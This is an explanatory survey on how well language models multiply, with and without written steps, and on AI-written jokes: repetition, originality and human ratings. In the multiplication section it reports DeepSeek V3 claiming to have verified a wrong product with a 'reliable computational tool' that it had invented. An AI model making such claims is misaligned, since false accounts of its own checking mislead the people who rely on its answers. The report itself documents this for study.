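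Writing out the steps relaxes the limit, because the working serves as memory and each new token brings another pass through all the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the benefit to a slightly idealised transformer depends on the number of steps.

| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What they add to a direct answer |
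|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Very little, if anything |
| Proportional to n | The ability to follow any fixed procedure that reads the input once and has a limited memory |
| Up to some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of n |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research, outlines the usual proof that a transformer can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps. The written tokens record the state and memory of a simulated computer, and the model carries out that computer's next step by writing more tokens.

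Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly n² digit products, which is well within what the last row of the table allows. But these results, too, are for the best possible weights, so they don't guarantee that a trained model will get every step right.

### Nearly correct answers from small models

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested how well five small open models multiply when answering directly. They gave each model 16,991 problems, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four digits. Each prompt was just the problem followed by an equals sign, and the model could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for working.

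Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Nearly half of the problems multiplied two two-digit numbers, so these averages don't show how quickly accuracy fell on longer numbers. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of problems right when the numbers had one or two digits, but only 26.5% when both had three. Google's Gemma 4 E2B fell from 40% on two-digit numbers to 2.6% on three-digit numbers, and to 0.8% when multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one.

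When Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by an average of only 1.1%. Wrong digits in the tens column still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. If the correct digit was 5, for example, the wrong digit was usually 1, 3, 7 or 9. The model seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

This fits a pattern that Bai and colleagues saw in their successful model, whose internal activity separated even digits from odd ones. But the pattern may not be general, because it was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama and Gemma, though those two may have been too inaccurate for it to appear.

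Carries made the problems harder, as they do in addition, but Wen and colleagues' explanation for wrong carries didn't work here. They had found that mistakes in sums cluster where a carry is close to changing. Bolton and colleagues found no such clustering for products of two-digit numbers, and the formula for addition fit the results worse than a flat line did. They think this is because a model has to work out several partial products and then add them, which mixes different mistakes together. The quantity that determines the carry also varies much more, staying below 3 when you add three numbers but reaching 17 in 99 × 99.

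In the highest columns, the mistakes looked more like those in addition. Of the wrong digits, 64% were off by one in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column, although few problems were long enough to have these columns.

### Direct answers from large models

An average score can hide occasional mistakes on easy problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, January 2026) proposed a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon, which is the largest size up to which a model gets every problem right. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers.

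When told to reply with only the integer, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126. It got all 15,876 products from 1 × 1 to 126 × 126 right, then answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. The "five" in the paper's title refers to another test, in which GPT-5.2 failed to say whether 11000 contains an even or odd number of ones.

The horizon can distinguish models with the same average. Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. But a single mistake determines the horizon. Qwen2.5 14B's horizon varied from 26 to 43 with different wordings of the same request. GPT-5.2's horizon of 126 also doesn't measure how often it fails on larger numbers.

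Sato's comparison of Qwen2.5 models suggests that larger ones rely less on memorised products. The smallest model was somewhat more accurate on problems that are common in web text (a correlation of 0.27), but for the largest the correlation was close to zero (0.04). Larger models also made more sensible mistakes. The smallest model answered 2 for 1 × 1, as if it had added the numbers. The 32B model's first mistake was to answer 1,006 for 34 × 29. The correct answer is 986, so the model got the units digit right and was off by 20.

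The best evidence for longer numbers comes from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026). The researchers asked 13 large models to multiply 1,000 pairs of four-digit numbers, the same type of problem that Bai and colleagues used. They included ten solved examples in each prompt and switched off reasoning, so the models had to answer at once.

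GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Qwen3.5-397B 99.3%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 65.7%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because they couldn't control how each provider ran its model. They also couldn't begin the reply with "Answer:" for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, which may have affected the results. With closed models, outside researchers have to trust that a setting to turn off reasoning works.

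Even with these doubts, the scores are far higher than those of older models. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPT-4 and a Llama model with 90 billion parameters still failed at multiplying four-digit numbers. By mid-2026, several models could usually give the answers directly.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and its partners estimated how long a person needs for questions that a model answers correctly half the time without written reasoning (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. These estimates combine 43 sets of questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, and the paper gives no separate estimate for mathematics.

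A time horizon, which rates tasks by how many minutes people need for them, would be a poor measure of long multiplication because those people could use a calculator. They would get a nine-digit product in a few seconds, so the question would count as easy even though it is hard for a model to answer directly.

### Longer products with written steps

The best recent scores come from *LLM Mental Math*, an informal comparison from June 2026 in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The test had only seven different multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and each model tried each problem five times. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

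The published results don't show whether the three top models reasoned before they answered. They very probably did, or at least could have. The first run of the same test, in May 2025, is described in *are llms any good at mental math*, which includes replies with long written working. The June scores are therefore evidence about written reasoning, and they don't show that a model can multiply nine-digit numbers when it answers directly.

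The replies from 2025 also show how written steps can help or fail. To multiply 1,234,567 by 8,901,234, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting split the second number into 8,900,000 and 1,234, multiplied each part separately and got the right total. At the ordinary setting, o3-mini correctly rewrote the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then replaced 98,766 with 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234, which made the final answer wrong. DeepSeek V3 tried several methods that gave different results, and settled on a wrong one after claiming to have checked it with a "reliable computational tool" that it had made up.

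The improvement since 2025 is real, but its size is uncertain. In the first run, no model got credit for the nine-digit product, but the expected answer was slightly wrong because the marking program used JavaScript, a programming language that rounds very large whole numbers. A correct reply could have been marked wrong. The June update fixed the error but didn't retest the older models. The same seven products had also been online for a year by then, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

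*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports that reasoning models, which write out their working, produced about 18 times as many tokens on basic mathematics as other models did, and were sometimes less accurate. When the researchers restricted the number of tokens, accuracy fell by up to 36%. Raising reasoning effort from low to high did not make GPT-5 or OpenAI's o-series models more accurate. Some working clearly helps with a long product, but more of it doesn't always help, and a calculator gives the answer with very little computation.

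### The weakness that remains

Models now struggle with multiplication mainly when they have to answer without writing out the steps. Under that condition, small models still get most three-digit products wrong, while the best large models make only occasional mistakes on four-digit numbers. With written steps, leading models can multiply much longer numbers.

We don't know how far the direct answers of the best models extend beyond four digits. As a rough illustration, suppose GPT-5.5's 98.5% accuracy on four-digit numbers came from an independent error chance of about one in a thousand in each of the 16 digit products. Its accuracy would then be about 93% for nine-digit numbers, 69% for 20 digits and 9% for 50. The real decline could be steeper, since Raju and Netrapalli found that errors in addition build up as the numbers get longer. Nobody appears to have published a test of GPT-5.5's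 direct answers at these lengths, or a comparable multiplication test for models released since June 2026.

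## The same few jokes: repetition and what counts as an original joke

A good model should give the same answer to a multiplication problem every time, because only one answer is right. Chat models also often repeat the same few jokes, even though a request for a joke has countless possible answers. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) measured this in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* Between January and March 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, they asked it for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation for each request.

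The researchers got 1,008 jokes, because one wording of the request sometimes produced more than one. Removing exact duplicates left 348 replies. Many of these differed only in an opening such as "How about this one", and ignoring such differences left 128. The researchers then grouped different wordings of the same pun and found that 25 jokes accounted for over 90% of the total.

The most common joke, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". Another, which appeared 119 times, was that scientists don't trust atoms because they "make up everything". The top four jokes accounted for about half of the total.

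The 25 jokes appeared unevenly, with 13 of them coming up fewer than 20 times each. That fits how a model normally writes, in which more likely text comes up more often. Jentzsch and Kersting had wondered whether OpenAI had given ChatGPT a fixed list of jokes, but random picks from a list would have produced each joke about equally often.

The study is less informative about how ChatGPT compares with people. Someone who had just told the scarecrow joke would choose another one, but ChatGPT started every conversation with no record of its earlier jokes. It would be fairer to compare it with a thousand people asked for one joke each. Some of them would surely tell the same joke, but the study had no such group.

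### Repetition in newer models

Andrej Karpathy made a similar observation about the models of 2026 on the podcast *No Priors* on 20 March (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). According to a transcript from Versolexis, he said that the best models can work for hours on a programming task but still tell the atoms joke, as they did three or four years earlier. In 2023 the atoms joke was only the fourth most common, at 12% of the total.

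Small tests since then suggest that which joke a model tells depends on the wording of the request. In 2025, the post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* reported that OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered "Tell me a funny joke" with the one about atoms. When the writer asked each model for five more, only one joke came from more than one model. For *AI asks* (2025), Axios asked five chatbots for the funniest joke they knew, and none mentioned atoms. But Claude and Meta AI told the same joke, about a library that may or may not have a book on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat.

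In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured repetition on a larger scale. They collected 30 jokes on each of 100 topics, such as an octopus, from models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some topics, human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). When the models wrote one joke per request, the average score was only 1.83.

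Two papers found language models repeating familiar jokes. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten replies from one model to "Tell me a funny joke". Three are the atoms joke, and four are about a chicken that went to a séance to get to the other side. *Persona Generators* (2026) mapped jokes by similarity and found that ordinary requests produced clusters about skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership.

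The evidence that models repeat the same jokes is therefore more than anecdotal, at least for models from 2025. Nobody appears to have run the thousand-joke test on the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Copying, reusing a template and lacking variety

A joke is copied if it already existed in almost the same words. Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 of the jokes ChatGPT told most often with an ordinary web search. Searching for matching wording catches this kind of copying, but misses a joke a model has retold in new words. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) instead checks whether anything in the pretraining text has a similar meaning. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because the developers don't publish that text.

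Reusing a template means changing the details of a known joke. In one old joke, a chicken crosses the playground to get to the "other slide". ChatGPT once replaced the chicken with a duck, and the joke still worked. Other changes ruined the original jokes. In one, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants "cold hard cash", and in another, a man puts his watch in the blender to "make time fly". ChatGPT combined the two into a joke about a man who puts his money in the blender to make time fly, which makes no sense.

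Variety is a property of a set of replies, so it has to be tested separately from originality. A program that read out a joke book would have plenty of variety but no originality, and the reverse would be true of a model that invented one good joke and told it to everyone.

### How many jokes are possible?

In *Are AI-generated Jokes Truly Original?* (2025), the psychologist Amir proposed a test of originality that identifies a joke by the two ideas it opposes and the logic that joins them, rather than by its wording. If a comedian compares scrolling through a dating app to reading a restaurant menu, the ideas are dating and food, and the menu links them. Under this test, another comedian who made the same comparison in entirely different words would be telling essentially the same joke.

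Amir uses this definition to estimate how many jokes are possible. Suppose that any two nouns can serve as the opposed ideas, and that each pair has ten possible links on average. With N nouns, the number of jokes J is:

J = 10 × N² / 2

The calculation divides by 2 because the order of the nouns doesn't matter. An adult English speaker knows about 14,000 nouns, which gives roughly 1 billion jokes. A large dictionary has about 80,000, which gives 32 billion. Amir calls these figures minimums because they leave out verbs, adjectives and the names of people.

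At about 20 tokens each, 32 billion jokes would take up 640 billion tokens. Amir estimates that a large model's training text is 1 to 10 trillion tokens, so the jokes would equal 6% to 64% of it. Most of that text isn't humorous, and popular jokes appear many times, so it can't contain every possible joke. A model could therefore write new ones in principle.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that nearly every pair of nouns has ten workable links. If only one combination in a thousand made a joke, the lower figure would fall to about a million, which would fit easily into the training text. A large number of possible jokes also doesn't mean that any particular joke is new. ChatGPT could have used the same nouns in 2023, but most of the jokes it told were the same 25.

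Amir's more useful suggestion is to pick two nouns at random and ask both a model and people for a joke about them. Few people have written a joke about an apple and a chair, so a model is unlikely to have one to copy. Grok 3's joke was that the apple sat alone on the chair because it "couldn't find its ripe match", which would work for any fruit. Amir's own punchline, that Newton was late that day, depends on the fruit being an apple.

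SemEval-2026, a research competition, also asked for jokes containing two given words. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes one entry, in which GPT-5 had to use "hammer" and "laptop". It wrote about someone who is told to do a "clean install" and lays out soap and a towel. The word "clean" links the two opposed ideas, installing software and washing. The hammer has almost nothing to do with the joke, so giving a model random nouns doesn't guarantee that it will connect them.

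A match with an existing joke doesn't prove copying either, because people often have the same idea independently. Amir describes a *New Yorker* caption contest for a cartoon of a cross between a car and a wolf, in which 1,096 people, or 17% of entrants, made a joke about a "hybrid".

### Do tokens make puns difficult?

One explanation for the stock puns is that models don't see letters or hear sounds. In 2023, ChatGPT told a joke about a bicycle that fell over because it was "two-tired". A person hears "too tired", but the model receives the two phrases as different tokens, which don't indicate that the phrases sound alike. If a model can't work out why such jokes are funny, it will tend either to repeat one from its training text or to produce a punchline that doesn't work.

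This explanation covers only puns that depend on sound or spelling. The atoms joke relies on two meanings of "make up", and ChatGPT's joke about a sad math book with too many "problems" works the same way. A model can learn both meanings of such words from how people use them, so tokens don't explain why the atoms joke came up 119 times.

GPT-5's "clean install" shows that newer models can fit a double meaning to an unusual request, but it is a weak test of the token explanation because both meanings belong to the same word. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* prints a reply with a failed pun on sound, in which the chicken goes to the séance "to get to the ouff-side". That reply came from a model trained with an experimental method, so it is poor evidence about commercial models.

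Models also have trouble with humour that doesn't depend on sound. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) asked models to explain 600 jokes, from traditional puns to jokes about the news, and no leading model at the time could reliably explain any type. Tokens may still make puns on sound harder. Researchers could measure this by asking current models for new puns on random words and comparing those that depend on sound with those that use one word in two senses.

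### Why training favours the familiar joke

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the repetition comes from the people who rate replies during preference tuning. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters prefer the more familiar of two equally good jokes, training will make that joke even more common.

*Verbalized Sampling* expresses this as a formula. Let p be the probability that the pretrained model gives a reply, which serves as a measure of how familiar the text is. The reward r that the raters' choices produce is the reply's real quality q plus a bonus for familiarity:

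r = q + α log p

The weight α is the strength of the raters' bias. Preference tuning raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities, and β is the strength of that penalty. The best result under these two pressures is:

p_new ∝ p^γ × e^(q/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. If several jokes are equally good, the factor with q is the same for all of them and has no effect. Tuning then raises each original probability to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters favour familiar text.

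Suppose the pretrained model is three times as likely to tell one joke as another. Raising the probabilities to the power of 2 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. If these are the only two jokes, the first one's share rises from 75% to 90%. The table shows the effect on four equally good jokes.

| | Before tuning | Power of 2 | Power of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| Joke B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
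| Joke C | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| Joke D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two requests get the same joke | 30% | 39% | 66% |

The model hasn't forgotten joke D, but at a power of 5 it would tell it less than once in a thousand requests.

To check whether raters have this bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings, using pairs in which both replies had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the reply to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The value of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another.

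This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show how strongly that affects jokes. The ratings were for helpfulness, and two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity. If clearer answers are also more typical, some of the apparent bias is a preference for better writing. γ also depends on β, which developers choose. The researchers measured probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so 0.57 can't be put straight into it.

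An earlier stage of training may also cause repetition. The model that told the séance joke four times in ten had been through standard training on example answers, the stage before preference tuning. The experimental method produced more variety, but also some nonsense, such as a warning not to leave clothes under trees because of squirrels. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data.

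### Why different models give similar answers

Repetition within one model would matter less if other models told different jokes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. Most of the requests had nothing to do with jokes. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and a program scored the similarity of every pair of answers, from about 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests to 1 for identical ones.

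In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

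Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a reliable set of human answers to compare the models' answers with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

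Nobody knows exactly why the models agree. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data or train on text that other models wrote. The 2025 post about the atoms joke suggests, as an untested guess, that once people publish conversations in which a chatbot tells that joke, later models may learn from them that this is how a chatbot answers. Raters at different companies may also like the same jokes.

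### Getting more variety from the same model

If tuning has only made the less familiar jokes improbable, a different request may bring them back. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for five jokes with their probabilities. The most likely single joke about coffee may always be the same one, but the most likely list of five contains five different jokes. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they needn't match the ones it uses to choose tokens.

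The table shows the results from *Verbalized Sampling*. The variety score is 100 × (1 − the average similarity of the jokes). People rated only three of the methods.

| Request | Variety score | Human rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| One joke | 30.0 | 1.83 |
| One joke, after thinking step by step | 39.9 | – |
| Another joke in the same conversation | 57.6 | – |
| Five jokes | 58.8 | 2.93 |
| Five jokes with probabilities | 62.5 | 3.01 |

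Most of the improvement comes from asking for several jokes. Simply asking for five jokes accounts for 28.8 of the 32.5 points gained, and asking for probabilities as well adds the other 3.7. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similarly small difference on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, asking for probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

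More variety doesn't make each joke original. One of Zhang and colleagues' example coffee jokes calls a sad coffee "Depresso", a familiar pun. An unusual request may do more for originality, because there is less to copy. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. The poems were often repetitive on common subjects and in common forms, but those written for especially rare or unusual requests were nearly as varied as human poems.

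The winning English entry at SemEval-2026 combined several of these methods. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, used GPT-5 and two Claude models to write 50 candidates for each request, including some that the models rated as improbable. They removed near-duplicates, then used a program trained on people's choices to pick which joke to submit. They think getting varied jokes from a model is becoming easy, and predicting which one an audience will like is harder.

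## How funny people find AI-written jokes

A new joke isn't necessarily funny, and the only direct way to find out is to try it on people. Researchers have done this with AI-written jokes since 2023. People preferred the model's jokes in some tests and clearly preferred the human ones in others. Much of this difference comes from whose jokes the models' were compared with.

### ChatGPT and ordinary people

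In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) gave the same nine comic tasks to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people they recruited online for $2.58 each. Three tasks asked for a new meaning for an acronym, such as "C.O.W.", and three for a funny answer to fill a blank, such as the name of a little-known room in the White House. The other three asked for an honest insult, for example to a friend who has just sung terribly. The researchers excluded 18 people who admitted copying, which left 945 jokes from 105 people. ChatGPT wrote 20 jokes for each task, 180 in total.

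Another 200 people each rated 54 of the jokes from 0 (not funny at all) to 6 (very funny), without knowing where they came from. ChatGPT's jokes averaged 2.63 and the human ones 2.20, and about 70% of the raters gave ChatGPT the higher average. It did better than 63% of the human writers at filling in blanks, 73% at acronyms and 87% at insults. Its success with insults surprised the researchers because OpenAI designed ChatGPT to avoid offensive text.

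In the same year, ChatGPT repeatedly told Jentzsch and Kersting the same 25 jokes. The type of request probably explains the difference, because a funny meaning for the acronym "C.O.W." is much harder to copy than a standard joke. Repetition is therefore poor evidence that a model can't be funny.

But ChatGPT was compared with a low standard. Both average ratings were below 3, the middle of the scale, and the human writers were ordinary people doing a small online job.

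### The average joke and the best joke

Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Funny?* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers in Sweden and Germany compared internet memes from three groups of 50: people working alone, people working with a language model, and the model working alone. Nearly 100 other people rated the memes for humour, creativity and how likely they were to share them. The memes the model made alone had the highest average ratings on all three. Among the top-rated memes, however, the funniest came from people working alone, and the most creative and shareable came from people working with the model.

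Both results can be true if human memes vary more in quality than the model's. As an invented example, suppose human memes average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the model's average 3.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 memes will typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. That gives about 5.3 for the best human meme and 4.9 for the model's best. A model can therefore beat the average human joke even when people write the funniest ones.

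The clearest evidence comes from Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 200 prompts from two websites where people submit answers and vote for the funniest. For each prompt, it included the human answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest, plus one answer each from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

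The researchers also included two comparisons that shouldn't be funny: a serious answer from GPT-4.1 and a popular human answer to a different prompt. Four native Japanese speakers rated every answer from 0 to 4 on several qualities.

| Answer | Funniness | Empathy | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
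| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 2.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 | 2.14 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 2.02 | 1.37 |
| Human, for a different prompt | 0.68 | 0.73 | 2.38 |

All three models came between the least popular human answers and the average ones. These newer models did worse than ChatGPT 3.5 had two years earlier. The human competition was probably stronger, because people who enter comedy contests for fun have more practice than people doing an online survey. The top human answers had also beaten at least nine others, and often a hundred or more, while each model had one try. The two studies also differed in language and type of joke, so they can't show how much each difference mattered.

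### What "empathy" means in the Oogiri ratings

Sakabe and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is a lack of empathy. They use "empathy" to mean how relatable an answer is, or how easily the reader can imagine the situation and the feelings in it.

One prompt asked players to tear up a coupon and say one line. The most popular human answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" GPT-4.1 answered, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?" Raters gave the human answer 3.00 for empathy and 2.00 for funniness, compared with 1.25 and 0.75 for GPT-4.1's answer.

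Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers scored 0.56 points lower on empathy and 0.35 lower on novelty than the most popular human answers. They scored only 0.05 lower on empathy than the average human answers, so they were about as relatable as a typical player's.

Empathy correlated more strongly with funniness than any other quality people rated. That doesn't prove that more relatable jokes would be funnier, since people may also relate to a situation more because it made them laugh. An answer can also be relatable without being funny. GPT-4.1's serious answers scored 2.02 for empathy, almost as high as Gemini's jokes, but only 0.98 for funniness.

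### Comparisons with professionals

Gorenz and Schwarz also compared ChatGPT 3.5 with *The Onion*, a satirical news site with professional writers. They gave the model 50 of the site's local news headlines and asked for 20 more in the same style. 217 students each rated five headlines from ChatGPT and five from *The Onion*, without knowing which were which, and found ChatGPT's at least as funny overall. This is impressive for a 2023 model, but ChatGPT had 50 professional examples to imitate, and imitating a comic style is easier than inventing one.

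Professional comedians were less impressed. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, 20 of them used 2023 chatbots to write material, and many found the results bland. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. It also tested whether the chatbots were useful to comedians, not whether an audience would laugh. Gorenz and Schwarz chose ordinary people as raters because they argued that experts pay more attention to how a work is built, while a general audience responds to how it feels.

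Another early comparison, *Humor in AI* (2024), found that GPT-4 and Claude wrote less funny captions for *New Yorker* cartoons than the top human contestants did. As in the Oogiri study, the models were compared with the best of many entries.

Researchers can use laughter instead of ratings to judge how funny a joke is, and it is a more natural measure than a score from 0 to 6. In 2025, Joe Toplyn and Ori Amir reported that jokes from Witscript, a joke-writing system built on language models, drew as much laughter as a professional writer's jokes. However, Toplyn developed Witscript, so a repeat of the study by researchers with no stake in the system would be more convincing.

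In a July 2026 paper, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues found a similar tie for celebrity roasts, in which comedians insult a famous guest (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor*, CHum 2026, edited by Miller, Amir and colleagues). They showed people short extracts from Comedy Central roasts and from roasts by GPT-4o. The ratings didn't differ significantly, though this doesn't prove that the two are equally funny. People were also poor at guessing which were which. GPT-4o relied on certain stock phrases to sound like a comedian. The researchers describe the work as exploratory.

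Models have matched professional writers in short, well-defined formats, such as a headline or a one-line insult. None of these studies tests a long comic routine, or a model that has to find its own subject and style, so the results don't support a simple ranking of models and professionals.

### The SemEval-2026 joke contest

Most of these studies compared one or two models with people. SemEval-2026, the research competition whose word-pair jokes came up earlier, compared dozens of joke-writing systems with one another. Under the rules in SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), each joke in English, Spanish or Chinese had to either include two words that rarely appear together or relate to a given news headline. A separate English task asked for captions of up to 20 words for short animated images. The organisers chose these constraints to make it hard to find an existing joke online. They rule out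 stock jokes such as the ones about the scarecrow and the atoms, but a system can still fit new words into an old template.

People saw two jokes written for the same constraint and voted for the funnier one. According to MWAHAHA's *Results*, the voters included internet volunteers and paid raters. The organisers used the votes to give each system a rating with a margin of error, and systems shared a rank if the votes didn't clearly favour one over the other.

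*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a humour-writing competition that 37 teams entered. Some trained models for humour, some used theories of comedy, and some had a model write many jokes and then pick one. For comparison, the organisers entered a simple system that used a plain prompt to ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for a joke. It tied for first place in every task. In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), a discussion on the competition's message board, Castro told one team that it shared first place with eight other systems, including the organisers' Gemini system.

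Most of the systems that used elaborate methods rated slightly above the plain prompt, but within the margin of error, so any improvement was too small for the votes to detect. People didn't enter any jokes, so we can't use the contest to compare AI-written jokes with human ones.

The entries date from January 2026, and none of the comparisons with human writers above includes a model from the second half of that year. In another paper from the July workshop, Amir, Ngo and colleagues had three professional comedians rate 200 jokes from GPT-5.4 and 200 from GPT-4o. They used the ratings to test automatic measures of originality, not to compare the models with people.

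### Predicting which joke people will choose

Tikhonov and Ivanov's entry generated 50 candidate jokes for every request and depended on choosing the right one. To learn what people like, they used 2,543 comparisons from their website, Humor Arena, where visitors choose between two jokes.

They first had a language model describe how the two jokes in each pair differed. This produced several thousand descriptions, which they grouped and reduced to 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. For any new pair of jokes, a language model judges which one has more of each feature. The taste model then combines these judgements in a weighted sum:

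D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₇d₁₇

Here dₖ is the difference between the two jokes on feature k, and wₖ is the weight of that feature, which the program learns from people's choices. Some weights can be zero. If D is positive, the taste model predicts that people will prefer the first joke, and if it is negative, the second. Repeating this for many pairs of candidates produces a ranking, and the top joke becomes the entry.

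The researchers tested the method on three sets of human choices. For comparison, they also asked a language model directly which joke was better.

| Where the choices came from | Taste model correct | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 41% |
| Paid raters | 64% | 32% |
| Humor Arena | 77% | 37% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the figures in the last column are strangely low, perhaps partly because of how the test counted unclear answers. The taste model's task was also easier than it would be with a real audience, because the researchers left out Humor Arena pairs that people had called equally good or equally bad.

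The taste model is much less accurate for a new audience. After training on Reddit votes, it predicted Humor Arena choices correctly only 51% of the time, no better than guessing. When trained on Humor Arena and tested on Reddit, it was correct 61% of the time. Tikhonov and Ivanov had no votes from the contest's audience to train on, so they used the Humor Arena version, which was probably well below 77% accurate for that audience.

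Their system tied for first with the plain Gemini prompt in English and Chinese. In Spanish it came second, behind a group that included that prompt. Their taste model predicts some choices well, but in this contest, generating 50 candidates and choosing among them with a trained selector gave no measurable advantage over one simple request.

### How a tournament ranks joke writers

Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used them in a tournament between nine models, each of which wrote a joke for each of 300 news headlines from SemEval. A judge compared every pair of jokes for each headline, which made 36 comparisons per headline and 10,800 in total. The main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had to pick the winner of each pair and name the comic devices in the winning joke and the faults in the losing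 one.

The tournament then needs to turn thousands of wins and losses into one list. HumorRank uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every joke writer a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with the same rating should each win half the time, and a model rated 150 points above its opponent should win about 70% of the time. A computer starts with equal ratings and adjusts them until the predicted win rates fit the actual results as closely as possible.

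| Model | Rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1307.5 | 84.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 1156.9 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1115.1 | 62.6% |
| HumorGen-7B | 1092.8 | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1037.5 | 52.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 1015.0 | 49.8% |
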